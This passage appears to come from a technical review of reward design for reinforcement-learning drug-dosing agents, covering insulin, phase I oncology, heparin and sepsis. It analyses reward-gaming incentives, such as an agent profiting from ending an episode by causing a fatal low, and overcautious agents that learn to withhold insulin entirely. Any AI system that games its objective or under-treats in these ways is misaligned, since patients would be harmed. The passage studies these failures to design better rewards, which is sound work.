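The size of a terminal penalty means nothing without the rewards around it. Sarkar (2026), in *Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control*, trains an insulin agent with a reward of −15,000 when glucose reaches 39 mg/dL or less. For every other reading, with a Kovatchev risk of k, the reward is:

$$10\,(100 - k)$$

An ideal reading earns 1,000, so the penalty cancels only 15 ideal readings, or 75 minutes of perfect control.

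The agent follows the design of G2P2C, an earlier algorithm that Hettiarachchi (2023) developed in *Reinforcement Learning-based Artificial Pancreas Systems to Automate Treatment in Type 1 Diabetes*. G2P2C's reward uses a much smaller scale, with −15 for readings of 39 or below and values between −1 and 0 for all others. If that scale comes from dividing the Kovatchev risk by 100, the two rewards rank ordinary readings identically. Multiplying G2P2C's reward by 1,000 and adding 1,000 would then give Sarkar's, except that the penalties differ by 1,000.

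Whether that added constant matters depends on whether the episode ends after the low. Hettiarachchi treats glucose control as a task that never ends and trains the agent on its average reward per step. The agent therefore can't end the episode to avoid further penalties, and −15 is just the reward for a very bad reading. The constant raises every policy's average reward by the same amount, so it doesn't change which policy is best.

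If a programmer reused the −15 penalty in a design where the episode ends at 39 mg/dL and γ is 0.99, the agent would again have an incentive to end episodes early. A Kovatchev risk of 15 at every step gives a reward of −0.15 per step, or a discounted total of −0.15/0.01 = −15, the same as the termination penalty. For any patient whose glucose would otherwise stay above about 216 mg/dL, the agent would therefore do better to cause a severe low, ignoring the reward it loses as glucose falls. Sarkar's version wouldn't have this problem under the same conditions. A patient with an average risk of 5 yields a reward of 950 per step, or a discounted total of 95,000. The agent would lose all of that on top of the 15,000 termination penalty, so most of the deterrent would come from the lost rewards.

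### A penalty for each remaining step

Kwon and colleagues scale the penalty to the time left in the episode. An episode terminates if blood glucose falls below 10 or rises above 600 mg/dL, and the agent then loses 2.0 for every remaining step. In a one-day episode, the penalty shrinks from 576 at the start to zero at the end, so an agent that keeps the patient within these limits all day is not penalized for the episode ending.

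They intend this to make early termination strictly worse than continuing. It works if no remaining step can cost more than 2.0, but one of their other penalties breaks that rule. When glucose is above 180 and the agent takes no action, it loses:

$$0.005\,(g - 180)$$

This reaches 2.0 at a glucose of 580 and 2.1 at 600. The agent can't avoid it by dosing constantly, because the simulator allows at most one insulin dose an hour and eight a day. If glucose were stuck just below 600, ending the episode would therefore bring a slightly smaller penalty than continuing. This gap is small enough to ignore, because glucose would have to stay within a range of 20 mg/dL and, with γ at 0.99, the agent would benefit from ending the episode only in about the last 50 minutes of the day. Earlier than that, discounting reduces the later inaction penalties enough to make continuing better, while the terminal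 penalty applies at once.

The shrinking penalty is a bigger concern. An hour before the end of the day, the agent loses 24 points of reward for killing the patient. If a patient's glucose is steady at 300 and the forecast after an ordinary correction dose shows it falling evenly to 180 over two hours, the dose earns more than 100 in delta-risk, the reward for reducing predicted risk. So for about the last four hours of the day, the agent can earn more from one good correction than it would lose by killing the patient.

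Other parts of the design make this less alarming. A dose big enough to push glucose below 10 would usually produce a forecast of a severe low, and the agent would lose reward immediately. But in that case the protection comes from the forecast, and the terminal penalty adds very little. The agent also observes the time of day, so it could learn to take more risks in the evening. Kwon and colleagues also evaluated their policies over seven days, and over that period the patient's survival matters as much at midnight as at any other time.

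The incentive to end an episode can also return through a limit on total risk. Kwon and colleagues' algorithms try to keep the running total below 100 per episode, and ending the episode stops it from growing. A patient steady at 300 adds 2.24 at every step and reaches the limit in under four hours. Some of the algorithms enforce the limit by subtracting a multiple of this risk from the reward. With a multiple of 1, the penalty for continuing at 300 is already larger than the penalty of 2.0 per step for ending the episode.

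A designer using this approach could fix most of these problems by adding a large fixed amount to the termination penalty and raising the 2.0 above the largest penalty that a remaining step can incur, including the weighted safety cost. The table below compares the four methods, with γ = 0.99 where it matters.

| Method | What the agent loses by ending the episode | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 at 10 or 1,000 mg/dL | 100,000 | Rare, very large penalties make learning noisy |
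| +100 at every step | The equivalent of 10,000 | Too small to guarantee safety if death takes hours |
| −15,000 at 39 mg/dL, with rewards up to 1,000 | 15,000 plus all later rewards | Much weaker if someone reuses it with negative rewards |
| 2.0 per remaining step | 576 at the start of the day, 24 an hour before the end | Fades to nothing by midnight |

### What an oversized penalty costs

In Massiani and colleagues' theory, no penalty is too large, because an agent that never fails never incurs it. They add that this holds only for exact solutions. When a neural network approximates the value of each state, a very large penalty can make the problem numerically difficult and discourage exploration, so they expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best in practice.

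Suppose that from a certain state, one course of treatment in 1,000 terminates almost immediately. With a penalty of 100,000, this should lower the state's value by 100. Fox and colleagues trained on batches of 256 examples. About 77% of batches drawn from such a state would contain no termination, which would make the agent's estimate too optimistic. A batch with one termination would lower the estimate by about 390, which is far too much. The agent would need about 2,400 examples from that state alone to estimate the average penalty to within about 65, a tenth of the typical return.

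The usual training method makes this worse because it squares each error, so an error of 100,000 counts 400 million times as much as an error of 5. Fox and colleagues instead used the Huber loss, which doesn't square large errors but grows in proportion to them, and found that training converged better.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues tested penalties from 0 to 5 in a small grid maze with a lava square, where a quarter of the agent's moves were replaced by random ones. With small penalties the agent ended up in the lava, and with large ones it took longer to settle on a policy. The penalty their algorithm estimated gave a good balance between safety and learning speed. The maze is far simpler than a patient, but the experiment isolates the effect of the penalty because nothing else changed.

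Too large a penalty makes the agent overly cautious about treatment. A correction dose that lowers the risk by 10 per step for two hours is worth about 214 in return. With a penalty of 100,000, the agent withholds that dose if it estimates the chance of termination at more than 0.2%. With a penalty of a million, the cutoff is 0.02%. A neural network trained on a few thousand similar situations can't reliably distinguish 0.02% from zero, so whether the patient gets insulin starts to depend on estimation errors. The agent also collects no evidence that the doses it avoids would have been safe.

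Which dosing error the agent is more cautious about depends on where the penalty applies. Fox and colleagues end episodes at both extremes, so an agent that withholds insulin indefinitely can eventually incur the penalty too. But the upper limit of 1,000 mg/dL is so far above the target range that the penalty is a weak deterrent for most of the rise. Hettiarachchi's reward applies the large penalty only to low glucose, so an agent that gives too little insulin never incurs it and loses at most 1 per step.

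## What happens to hypoglycaemia, hyperglycaemia and rare failures when the reward changes?

A harsher penalty for low glucose can shift harm from lows to highs, prevent rare failures, or make the agent treat too little. These effects are easy to confuse because each can reduce the time spent below 70 mg/dL. Telling them apart requires an experiment that changes only the reward and reports lows, highs and failures separately, and few experiments do both.

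### Nine rewards for one patient

*Controlling Blood Glucose For Patients With Type 1 Diabetes*, from a group in Tromsø, Norway, makes the broadest comparison. It trains the same algorithm with nine rewards on one virtual patient from the Hovorka model, an alternative to the Virginia and Padova simulator. The patient takes insulin at each meal in a fixed ratio to the estimated carbohydrates, and the agent controls the rest of the insulin. The estimates are off by up to 30%, so the meal doses are often wrong. If a dose is too large, the agent can only respond by switching off the pump.

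The group tested each policy on 100 simulated periods of 36 hours. They ran the whole experiment twice, first with one unit of insulin for every 30 grams of carbohydrate and then with a stronger dose of one unit for every 25 grams. The table gives the percentage of time that glucose was in range, low (below 72 mg/dL) or high (above 180 mg/dL).

| Reward | In range, 30 g | Low, 30 g | High, 30 g | In range, 25 g | Low, 25 g | High, 25 g |
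|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed doses, no learning | 83.5 | 2.4 | 14.1 | 79.2 | 14.7 | 6.1 |
| Binary (72 to 180) | 86.9 | 6.7 | 6.4 | 92.0 | 4.9 | 3.2 |
| Tight binary (98 to 118) | 85.0 | 0.6 | 14.4 | 90.5 | 1.8 | 7.7 |
| Distance from 108 | 86.5 | 4.5 | 9.1 | 91.4 | 1.6 | 7.0 |
| Squared distance | 89.8 | 4.1 | 6.1 | 92.8 | 2.5 | 4.6 |
| Gaussian | 84.4 | 6.2 | 9.5 | 91.4 | 1.4 | 7.1 |
| Kovatchev risk | 86.6 | 3.8 | 9.7 | 91.5 | 1.6 | 6.9 |
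| "T1D" (−100 below 54) | 88.1 | 0.5 | 11.4 | 87.8 | 0.1 | 12.1 |
| Tight "T1D" (low starts at 90) | 83.6 | 0.0 | 16.4 | 86.9 | 0.2 | 13.0 |
| Hovorka path | 89.0 | 0.0 | 11.1 | 91.0 | 0.1 | 8.9 |

The binary reward gives the agent the same reward for a low as for a high. Under it, the patient on the weaker meal doses spent almost equal time below and above the target range. The T1D reward, which gives −100 for severe lows, reduced time low by 88 minutes a day compared with the binary reward and increased time high by 71 minutes. With the stronger meal doses, the trade-off was less favourable, with time low falling by 69 minutes a day and time high rising by 129 minutes.

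The squared-distance reward gave the most time in range in both experiments. It beat the binary reward, which rewards time in range directly, probably because a reward that changes gradually with glucose is easier to learn from. But the patient was hypoglycaemic for 4.1% of the time in one experiment and 2.5% in the other, far more than with the T1D reward. Comparing the policies only on time in range would therefore favour one of the less safe ones.

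Using the Kovatchev risk as the reward did little to prevent hypoglycaemia. With the weaker meal doses, it led to more hypoglycaemia than fixed dosing did, which fits a formula that treats glucose levels of 70 and 180 mg/dL as equally bad.

A reward can also reduce lows without penalising them more heavily. The tight binary reward treats both sides alike, but its band of 98 to 118 mg/dL is much closer to the low threshold than to the high one. An agent that aims for this band keeps a margin of 26 mg/dL above a low. The Hovorka reward penalises the squared distance from a planned path back to the target. The path falls in a straight line when glucose is high and rises faster when it is low. A high reading incurs only a small penalty as long as glucose is falling on schedule, so the reward does not encourage a large dose to speed up the correction. This reward almost eliminated lows and gave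 more time in range than the T1D reward in both experiments.

The meal ratio mattered about as much as the reward. Under fixed dosing, the stronger ratio raised the time spent with low glucose from 2.4% to 14.7%. Under the distance reward, it lowered that time from 4.5% to 1.6%, perhaps because the agent had fewer episodes of high glucose to correct with extra insulin. A ranking of rewards from one setting may therefore not hold in another.

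The results also come from a single patient. The Tromsø group reports the spread across simulated days but not across repeated training runs, so some of the differences in the table could be due to chance in training. The group also doesn't report time below 54, so the experiment can't show how the penalty of 100 affected the severe lows it targets.

### The same exchange in other tests

*Hybrid Control Policy for Artificial Pancreas via Ensemble Deep Reinforcement Learning* compares three rewards on ten virtual adults, using the same network and training settings for each. Two use the Kovatchev and Magni risks. The third is a zone reward that is highest from 100 to 140 mg/dL and falls faster below that range than above it. A run fails if glucose goes below 39 or above 400 mg/dL.

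| Reward | In range | Below 70 | Above 180 | Runs without failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kovatchev risk | 82.7% | 0.8% | 16.5% | 99.1% |
| Magni risk | 76.4% | 0.4% | 23.2% | 100% |
| Zone reward | 83.5% | 0.3% | 16.2% | 100% |

Replacing the Kovatchev risk with the Magni risk cut the average patient's time with low glucose by about 6 minutes a day and increased time with high glucose by about 96 minutes. This fits the Magni risk's light penalty for moderate highs. The zone reward did better on every measure, but the shape of its curve may not be the only reason, because it also used terminal penalties of −20 for a low and −10 for a high, while the other two rewards used −15 for both.

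Fox and colleagues report a similar trade-off between a learned policy and a PID controller, a conventional controller that sets the dose from the current glucose error, its accumulated total and its rate of change. In the version with meal announcements, each meal also triggered an automatic insulin dose under both controllers. The figures are medians over 9,000 ten-day runs, with the range of the middle half of the runs in brackets.

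| | Learned policy | Conventional controller |
|---|---|---|
| Magni risk | 4.24 (3.0–6.5) | 8.31 (4.7–10.4) |
| In range | 77.1% (71.8–83.0) | 76.5% (70.5–82.0) |
| Below 70 | 0.00% (0.0–0.9) | 3.23% (0.0–8.8) |
| Above 180 | 22.4% (16.6–27.7) | 18.7% (12.9–23.2) |

Time in range was nearly the same under the learned policy and the conventional controller, but patients on the learned policy spent their out-of-range time with high glucose instead of low. The reduction in low glucose was largest in the worse runs. A quarter of the conventional controller's runs had at least 8.8% of the time below 70 mg/dL, more than twice the American Diabetes Association's goal of under 4%. But a quarter of the learned policy's runs had at least 27.7% of the time above 180 mg/dL, which misses the goal of under 25%.

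Fox and colleagues tuned both controllers to minimise the same Magni risk, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward. It shows what a flexible neural network can do with that score that a simpler formula can't, but not what the network would have done with a different score. Fox and colleagues tried other rewards but give no figures for them.

A newer comparison, *Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), has the same limitation. It tested several algorithms on virtual adults for 14 days. With PPO, a standard algorithm, the patients had low blood glucose 2.2% of the time and high blood glucose 20.5% of the time. With Safe-PPO, a safety-oriented version, the figures were 1.9% and 22.1%. Safe-PPO therefore reduced time with low glucose by about 4 minutes a day and increased time with high glucose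 by about 23 minutes, but differences between patients were more than ten times as large as either change. In adolescents, Safe-PPO slightly reduced time with low glucose without increasing time with high glucose.

Liu and colleagues' own method, RiskGated, had the highest time in range in adults, at 82.0%, but its patients had low blood glucose 4.2% of the time, almost twice as much as under PPO. Liu and colleagues still rank it first overall, based on its average rank for time in range, lows and highs. This average gives lows and highs equal weight, so a method that ranked fourth on lows could come first.

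Accepting some high glucose to prevent lows can be a good trade-off for an individual patient. In *Challenging common bolus advisor for self-monitoring type-I diabetes patients using Reinforcement Learning* (2020), agents trained on three virtual adults learned to give less insulin with the last meal of the day. One patient no longer had night-time lows, but had about two hours of mildly high glucose, below 250 mg/dL, around dinner. Most clinicians would probably accept that, because a low during sleep is especially dangerous if the patient doesn't notice it.

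### What prevents a rare disaster?

Fox and colleagues also ran the most direct test of a terminal penalty. They counted a catastrophic failure whenever glucose fell below 5 mg/dL during a ten-day run. In six simulated patients, a mixture of easy and difficult cases, adding the penalty of 100,000 cut failures from 4.2% of runs to 0.2%. These rates are useful for comparing policies but too high to use as forecasts, because the simulated patients, unlike real people, never eat sugar to treat a low.

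If each patient had 300 test runs, as in the main experiment, there would be about 76 failures without the penalty and 4 with it. Random variation in meals alone is very unlikely to explain this gap. But each patient's 300 runs would come from only three trained policies, and one very bad policy could account for most of the 76 failures. The paper doesn't break the failures down by policy, so luck in training could explain part of the effect.

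Several changes that left the reward alone had effects of similar size or larger:

| What changed | Virtual patients | Failures before | Failures after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding the terminal penalty | 6 | 4.2% | 0.2% |
| Using new random meals and sensor errors in every training episode | 7 | 2.05% | 0.15% |
| Reserving half of the network's output range for "no insulin" | 1 | 6.6% | 0% |
| Choosing a saved policy by its safety record instead of using the last one | 30 | Almost 50% | 0.07% |
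| Then keeping the best of three trainings | 30 | 0.07% | 0% |

The changes can't be ranked precisely from the table because its rows cover different patients, but the choice of saved policy clearly had a large effect on the failure rate. A network that controls glucose well can become dangerous after a few more rounds of training. Fox and colleagues saved a version, called a checkpoint, after each round and tested it on ten simulated days. Almost half of the test runs failed when they used the last checkpoint, and nearly a fifth failed when they used the one with the lowest average risk. The rate fell to 0.07% only when they first discarded every checkpoint that had let glucose drop below 30 during its ten days, and then picked the one with the lowest risk from the rest.

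The agents that produced those unsafe checkpoints had all trained with the terminal penalty. In theory, a penalty of 100,000 makes fatal hypoglycaemia a bad outcome, but the network still has to learn which doses lead to it, and can later forget. The filter at 30 mg/dL is also a safety threshold, but it is applied after training instead of in the reward.

The network's action range runs from −1 to 1, and Fox and colleagues treat every negative value as "no insulin", so an untrained network withholds insulin about half the time. When they shifted the range for one child so that all of it delivered insulin, failures rose from none to 6.6% of runs. When they did not scale the maximum dose to each patient's needs, the median risk in four difficult patients rose from 9.92 to 11.23.

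*Bootstrapping Personalized Insulin Therapy via Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Basu, Kondrup and colleagues) also relies on the action range, capping each dose at 2.5 units for adults and 1 unit for children because a large dose could be fatal. The agent acts every nine minutes, so an adult could still receive almost 17 units in an hour. With the cap, an overdose takes several wrong decisions in a row, each made after a new glucose reading.

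Liu and colleagues varied both a penalty and a hard limit in one controller, RiskGated. It predicts the risk of each possible dose, subtracts a penalty for that risk from the reward during training, and rejects any dose whose predicted risk is above a threshold. Loosening the threshold could substantially increase time below 70. Changing the penalty's weight from 0 to 1 had no consistent effect on safety, which they attribute to the threshold still rejecting risky doses. However, they report only total reward and cost for the penalty test, so it can't show whether lows and highs moved in opposite directions.

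A designer can also keep the reward and change how the agent averages it. An ordinary agent maximises the average return, so a good result in most runs can make up for a disaster in a few. Jonnalagadda, Namboori and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Expectation*, use an objective that gives bad returns extra weight:

$$J_\beta = \frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta R}\right]$$

R is the return, 𝔼 is the average over runs, and a negative β makes the agent averse to risk. Suppose a cautious policy always returns −10, while a bolder one returns −5 except in one run in a thousand, when it returns −1,000. The bolder policy has the better average, about −6, but with β at −0.01 its value falls to about −314, while the cautious policy's stays at −10.

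The rewards are the same in both calculations, so the reward alone doesn't determine which policy the agent prefers. In tests on a range of control tasks, Jonnalagadda and colleagues found that adjusting β gave stable control over the trade-off between risk and return.

### Counting failures that almost never happen

Fox and colleagues also trained policies by starting from a network that already worked for another patient. These policies failed in 20 of 9,000 ten-day runs (0.22%). None of the failures occurred in the first five test seeds, which set the random meals and sensor errors. Those five seeds cover 450 runs and more than 12 years of simulated treatment, which is more testing than many papers report.

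A failure rate of 0.22% per ten-day run would produce about one failure in 450 runs on average. If failures are independent, a policy with this rate has about a 37% chance of passing the smaller test of 450 runs without a failure. Seeing no failures in that test shows, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about 0.67% per run. Even the measured rate of 0.22% means about an 8% chance of a failure over a year.

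Run length matters as well. With three-day runs, Fox and colleagues saw only 5 failures, a rate of about 0.05%, and concluded that longer runs have higher failure rates. That is true per run, but the risk per day barely changed. At the daily rate of the ten-day runs, which had 20 failures, three-day runs would have 6, close to the 5 they found. Comparisons between papers with different run lengths should therefore use failures per day.

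Failures are so rare here that small differences between their rates mean little. Without meal announcements, the learned policy failed in 0.07% of runs and the conventional controller in 0.12%. That is about 6 failures against 11, a gap that chance could easily produce. Reliably distinguishing a rate of 0.1% from one of 0.2% would take roughly 23,500 independent runs of each policy. The Tromsø experiment had 100 runs per reward in each setting, which gives some information about everyday lows and highs but almost none about rare failures.

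Medians don't show the bad runs. The learned policy with meal announcements had a median of 0.00% of the time below 70, so at least half of the runs had practically no lows. But a quarter of the runs spent 0.9% of the time or more below 70. With 9,000 runs of ten days each, that quarter alone spent at least 200 days below 70. The abstract gives a total of 6 days, down from 4,610, which doesn't fit the paper's own results. The reduction is still very large, but smaller than the 99.8% given in the abstract.

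Failures also cluster in particular patients. In the experiment with varied training conditions, one virtual adult, who had the highest failure rate across experiments, accounted for much of the difference. An average over 30 patients can look safe while one is in serious danger. The average is also weak evidence of how the policy would perform on patients it never trained on, a problem that Kwon and colleagues studied directly.

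### When caution becomes under-treatment

Preventing lows means accepting some extra time with high glucose. But when a policy adds highs without preventing any more lows, the patient is getting too little insulin. This probably happened in two of the comparisons above. With the weaker meal doses, the tight T1D and Hovorka rewards both reduced lows to zero, but the patient spent 16.4% of the time high under the tight T1D reward, compared with 11.1% under the Hovorka reward. The Magni reward led to slightly more lows than the zone reward and 7 percentage points more time high.

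In the most extreme case, agents trained from scratch on one of Fox and colleagues' virtual adolescents reliably learned to give no insulin, and the patient's glucose was high 97% of the time. The terminal penalty caused this because the patient was the only virtual one whose glucose stayed below the upper limit of 1,000 mg/dL for ten days without insulin. The agents could therefore be certain of avoiding the penalty by giving none.

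The size of the rewards made withholding insulin attractive. The sensor reads no higher than 400, where the Magni risk is 56.3, so leaving the patient untreated forever lowers the agent's return by at most about 5,600, while one fatal episode of low glucose lowers it by 100,000. Early in training, when the agent can't yet distinguish a helpful dose from a lethal one, withholding insulin scores better than experimenting with it. The agent then stopped exploring and never learned that small doses were safe. When Fox and colleagues started from a network trained on another patient, the adolescent's time with high glucose fell to 39%.

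This patient was also one of the six used to test the terminal penalty. A policy that gives no insulin can't cause a fatal low, so part of the drop in failures from 4.2% to 0.2% may come from an agent that had stopped treating this patient. The failure rate alone doesn't show how much of the drop came from better dosing.

Dénes-Fazakas, Szilágyi and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, compared four rewards, with and without ending the training episode when glucose crossed a limit. Noisy sensor readings made episodes end more often, which made training very difficult. The best result, 68% time in range, came from a smooth bump-shaped reward without early endings. The policies avoided hypoglycaemia but allowed significant hyperglycaemia.

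The placement of the rewards may be partly responsible. As printed, the three smooth curves peak between 135 and 141 mg/dL, in the upper half of the target range. The agent also received only one earlier value each for glucose and insulin, so it had little information about how much insulin was still active. That would favour cautious dosing whatever the reward.

Leaving a penalty for treatment out of the reward can also push doses up. *medR* (2026), a method for designing rewards for treatment policies learned from hospital records, includes such a penalty. Policies trained on hand-made rewards without one tended to recommend higher doses, though this doesn't show which doses were better for the patients.

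### A penalty for each toxic reaction

The cleanest recent test comes from cancer drug dosing. A phase I trial gives a new drug to small groups of patients to find the highest dose with an acceptable rate of severe side effects, called dose-limiting toxicities. Yuan (2026), in *Transformer-Based Reinforcement Learning for Phase I Dose Allocation*, trained a policy that decides after every three patients whether to lower, keep or raise the dose for the next group. If the policy chooses "lower" at the lowest dose, the trial stops.

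The agent receives +1 if the trial ends with the right dose or stops when no dose is safe. A wrong recommendation or a mistaken stop gives −1. Each toxicity subtracts 0.05, so the difference between a right and a wrong recommendation equals the penalty for 40 toxicities. Yuan then repeated the training without the toxicity penalty. A fixed statistical rule picked the final dose in both versions, so the penalty could affect only the doses patients received during the trial.

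The table gives results over 5,000 simulated trials. Each range for the learned policies covers two training speeds, with five training runs at each. The last row covers four established designs that use the same rule for the final dose.

| | Right decision | Toxicities per trial | Patients on unsafe doses | Mistaken stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, penalty 0.05 | 56.1–56.8% | 6.5–7.0 | 18–19% | 2.1–3.5% |
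| Learned, no penalty | 59.5–60.5% | 9.1–9.8 | 32–36% | 0.4–0.8% |
| Established designs | 58.8–59.6% | 8.2–8.4 | 27–29% | 0.7–0.8% |

At the same training speed, the penalty reduced toxicities by 23 to 33% and the share of patients on unsafe doses by 40 to 51%. But the policy made the right decision about 3.5 percentage points less often. It also stopped more trials by mistake, abandoning drugs that had an acceptable dose. These mistaken stops, the trial's equivalent of under-treatment, were still uncommon.

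The comparison between the learned policies is more reliable than their comparison with the established designs. Those designs have their own rules for dropping toxic doses, which the learned policy lacks, and the designs' figures come from single simulations.

The penalised policy became more cautious as the number of possible doses grew, and its accuracy fell below that of the established designs in trials with eight or ten doses. The fixed penalty of 0.05 per toxicity probably contributes to this. A trial with four doses enrols up to 24 patients, and one with ten doses enrols up to 60. At a toxicity rate of 25%, the expected total penalty in a full trial rises from 0.30 to 0.75, while the reward for the right dose stays at 1. Dividing the penalty by the number of patients would keep the balance between penalty and reward constant.

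Yuan warns against using total reward to compare these policies. At one of the two training speeds, the penalised policy scored −0.130, ahead of all four established designs. The best of those, the continual reassessment method, scored −0.161. But these scores subtract 0.05 for each toxicity, and that weight is a judgment. Without the penalties, the continual reassessment method scores about 0.26 and the penalised policy about 0.20. The two would tie at a penalty of about 0.034 per toxicity, so a modest reduction in the penalty would reverse the ranking.

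Among policies trained with the same penalty, the one with the highest total reward can look worse on other measures. In a separate test of training settings, the version with the highest total reward (−0.110) made the fewest right decisions (55.1%) and the most mistaken stops (4.4%). Its reward was higher because it caused fewer toxicities.

Yuan therefore recommends reporting accuracy, mistaken stops, toxicities and unsafe doses side by side. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) similarly used two rewards for insulin dosing. The main reward penalised both low and high blood glucose, so a policy could earn a higher return without causing fewer lows. The second penalised only lows, so a reduction in highs could not offset an increase in lows.

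## What changes when the policy is learned from patient records?

Insulin is unusual because it has a simulator good enough to train on. For most hospital drugs, researchers have only records of what doctors gave and what happened next. Learning a policy from these records, without trying new doses, is called offline reinforcement learning. GLUCOSE, the insulin model for patients after heart surgery, was trained this way. The designer can write the same reward as for a simulator, but a penalty appears in the training data only for patients who incurred it.

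### What a penalty can teach

Patient records contain few disasters because doctors work to prevent them. In *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026) counted insulin changes in 12,238 intensive-care patients. Staff raised the insulin rate 39,342 times after a glucose reading above 180 mg/dL, but cut or stopped it only 2,049 times after a reading below 70. Doses large enough to kill are far rarer. If the records contain no fatal lows, a penalty of 100,000 for a fatal low has no effect on what the agent learns.

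The agent still has to estimate the returns of untried doses, and it tends to overestimate the ones it chooses. Most methods estimate the return of each possible dose and pick the dose with the highest estimate. Suppose 25 doses all have a true return of −10, and the estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 5. The highest of the 25 estimates will be about 0 on average, so the chosen dose looks far better than it is. In a simulator, the agent would try that dose, incur the penalty and correct its estimate, but it can't do this when it learns only from patient records.

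Offline algorithms therefore keep the agent close to the recorded doses. Beolet and colleagues compared three of them using artificial-pancreas records. Batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) restricts the policy to doses like those in the records. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) lowers the estimated value of unfamiliar doses, and TD3-BC adds a training term that favours copying the recorded dose. With any of these, the policy can avoid a dangerous dose because past doctors avoided it, even if the reward barely penalises that dose. But the policy also can't depart far from past practice, including its mistakes.

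Patient records also make it hard to separate the effect of a dose from the reason for giving it. *Applications of machine learning in decision analysis for dose management for dofetilide* (Levy, Biswas and colleagues, 2019) examines a heart-rhythm drug that can itself trigger a fatal rhythm. Patients start it in hospital under monitoring, and doctors lower the dose if the heart trace shows a warning sign. Of 354 patients, 44 had to stop taking the drug. The agent received a reward of −10 for the last dose before the drug was stopped and 0 for every other dose.

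Dose reductions were associated with about one-fifth the odds of success, probably because doctors reduced the dose for patients who were already in trouble. But the −10 penalty then often follows a reduction, even when reducing was right. An agent can avoid wrongly attributing the penalty to the reduction only if its state separates patients with the warning sign from those without it. Levy and colleagues sorted all patients into eight groups, but values of the warning measurement overlapped widely between groups.

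The agent agreed with doctors on 96.1% of the doses held back for testing, but doctors changed the dose so rarely that a rule of never changing it would agree 92.9% of the time. Agreement also can't show that the agent would have prevented any of the 44 failures.

### Heparin: one blood test, one reward

Heparin is a simpler case because the test that guides the dose also supplies the reward. The test measures clotting time as activated partial thromboplastin time (aPTT), and the usual target is 60 to 100 seconds. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support* (2019) describes how Nemati and colleagues (2016) trained an agent on 4,470 intensive-care patients, using 48 hours of data and six dose levels. Their reward is the double-logistic curve that Eghbali and colleagues later used for blood pressure, with steps at 60 and 100 seconds. It has the same weakness, because the reward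 is nearly the same at 105 and 200 seconds, although the patient at 200 is in much more danger of bleeding. The curve also weights the risks of clotting and bleeding equally, whereas asymmetric penalties are common in insulin dosing.

Flat stretches in the reward function matter more when rewards are scarce. According to *Clinical decision making under uncertainty*, staff usually measure aPTT every four to six hours, so 48 hours of records contain roughly 8 to 12 readings. If a dose lowers a patient's aPTT from 150 seconds to 110, the reward doesn't reflect the improvement.

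Even so, *Development and Validation of Heparin Dosing Policies Using an Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that later studies widely adopted this reward, and it uses the same one. It changes the learning method to BCQ, which keeps the policy close to the doses clinicians gave. *Model Based Reinforcement Learning for Personalized Heparin Dosing* (2023) tailors the policy to each patient's data instead of learning one policy for everyone. *OMG-RL* (2024) replaces the hand-designed reward with one inferred from clinicians' past doses.

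The most informative check came from Lin and colleagues (2018), whose work Liu and colleagues describe in their review of intensive care. After adjusting for age, weight, severity of illness and past clots or bleeds, they found that patients whose heparin doses were closer to the policy's had fewer clots and bleeds. Unlike a comparison of returns, this test doesn't depend on the reward. But a doctor who sees a patient start to bleed will change the heparin dose, so complications may have caused some of the departures from the policy.

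### Sepsis: a reward for survival

Doctors treat low blood pressure in sepsis with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that tighten blood vessels. They disagree about how much of each to give, and no single measurement shows whether the dose was right. Komorowski and colleagues (2018) therefore trained their agent to maximise the chance of surviving 90 days. They averaged each patient's data over four-hour windows and sorted the results into 750 states.

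Survival is hard to game as a reward because it is the outcome that matters, but it gives the agent little information. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues, 2017) used records of 17,898 patients, of whom 2,315 died. Each record covers up to 72 hours, or 18 four-hour windows, which all share a single survival reward. If one way of dosing raised survival from 87% to 88%, a valuable improvement, a clinical trial would need about 17,000 patients on each treatment to detect it reliably. The agent has records of about that many patients in total, spread over 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses and every degree of illness.

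Liu and colleagues add that survival at 90 days depends partly on what happens after intensive care. They also criticise Komorowski and colleagues for ignoring other treatments and short-term stability, and for losing detail by sorting patients into groups. Raghu and colleagues reward survival of the intensive-care stay rather than survival at 90 days. This ties the outcome more closely to the doses, but a patient who leaves intensive care and dies a week later counts as a success.

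### Adding organ failure and lactate

To give feedback sooner, Raghu and colleagues added two measures of severity. The SOFA score (Sequential Organ Failure Assessment) adds up points for failing organs. Lactate is a substance that builds up in the blood when cells get too little oxygen. For each four-hour window, their reward is:

$$r = -0.025\,[\text{SOFA unchanged and above 0}] - 0.125\,\Delta\text{SOFA} - 2\tanh(\Delta\text{lactate})$$

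Here Δ means the change since the previous window, and the term in square brackets is 1 if the condition is true and 0 otherwise. Tanh levels off at 1 and −1, so a change in lactate can add or subtract at most 2. The agent also receives +15 if the patient survives intensive care and −15 if not. Raghu and colleagues kept the severity terms small so that they wouldn't outweigh this final reward.

*Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making* (2024) reuses these terms to stabilise training. *Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses similar terms with different weights and adds a penalty of 0.1 times the SOFA score in every window. Its printed formula subtracts the new lactate value from itself, which always gives zero, so the table assumes the intended term was the change in lactate. The last two rows divide each penalty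 by the gap between the rewards for survival and death.

| | Raghu and colleagues | 2022 version |
|---|---|---|
| Survival or death | ±15 | ±25 |
| SOFA rises by 1 point | −0.125 | −1 |
| Lactate rises by 1 mmol/L | −1.52 | −1.52 |
| Drop in survival chance equal to the SOFA rise | 0.4 percentage points | 2 percentage points |
| Drop in survival chance equal to the lactate rise | 5.1 percentage points | 3 percentage points |

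The two designs differ fivefold in the weight they give one SOFA point relative to survival. In Raghu and colleagues' version, a 1 mmol/L rise in lactate counts as much as a 12-point rise in SOFA score.

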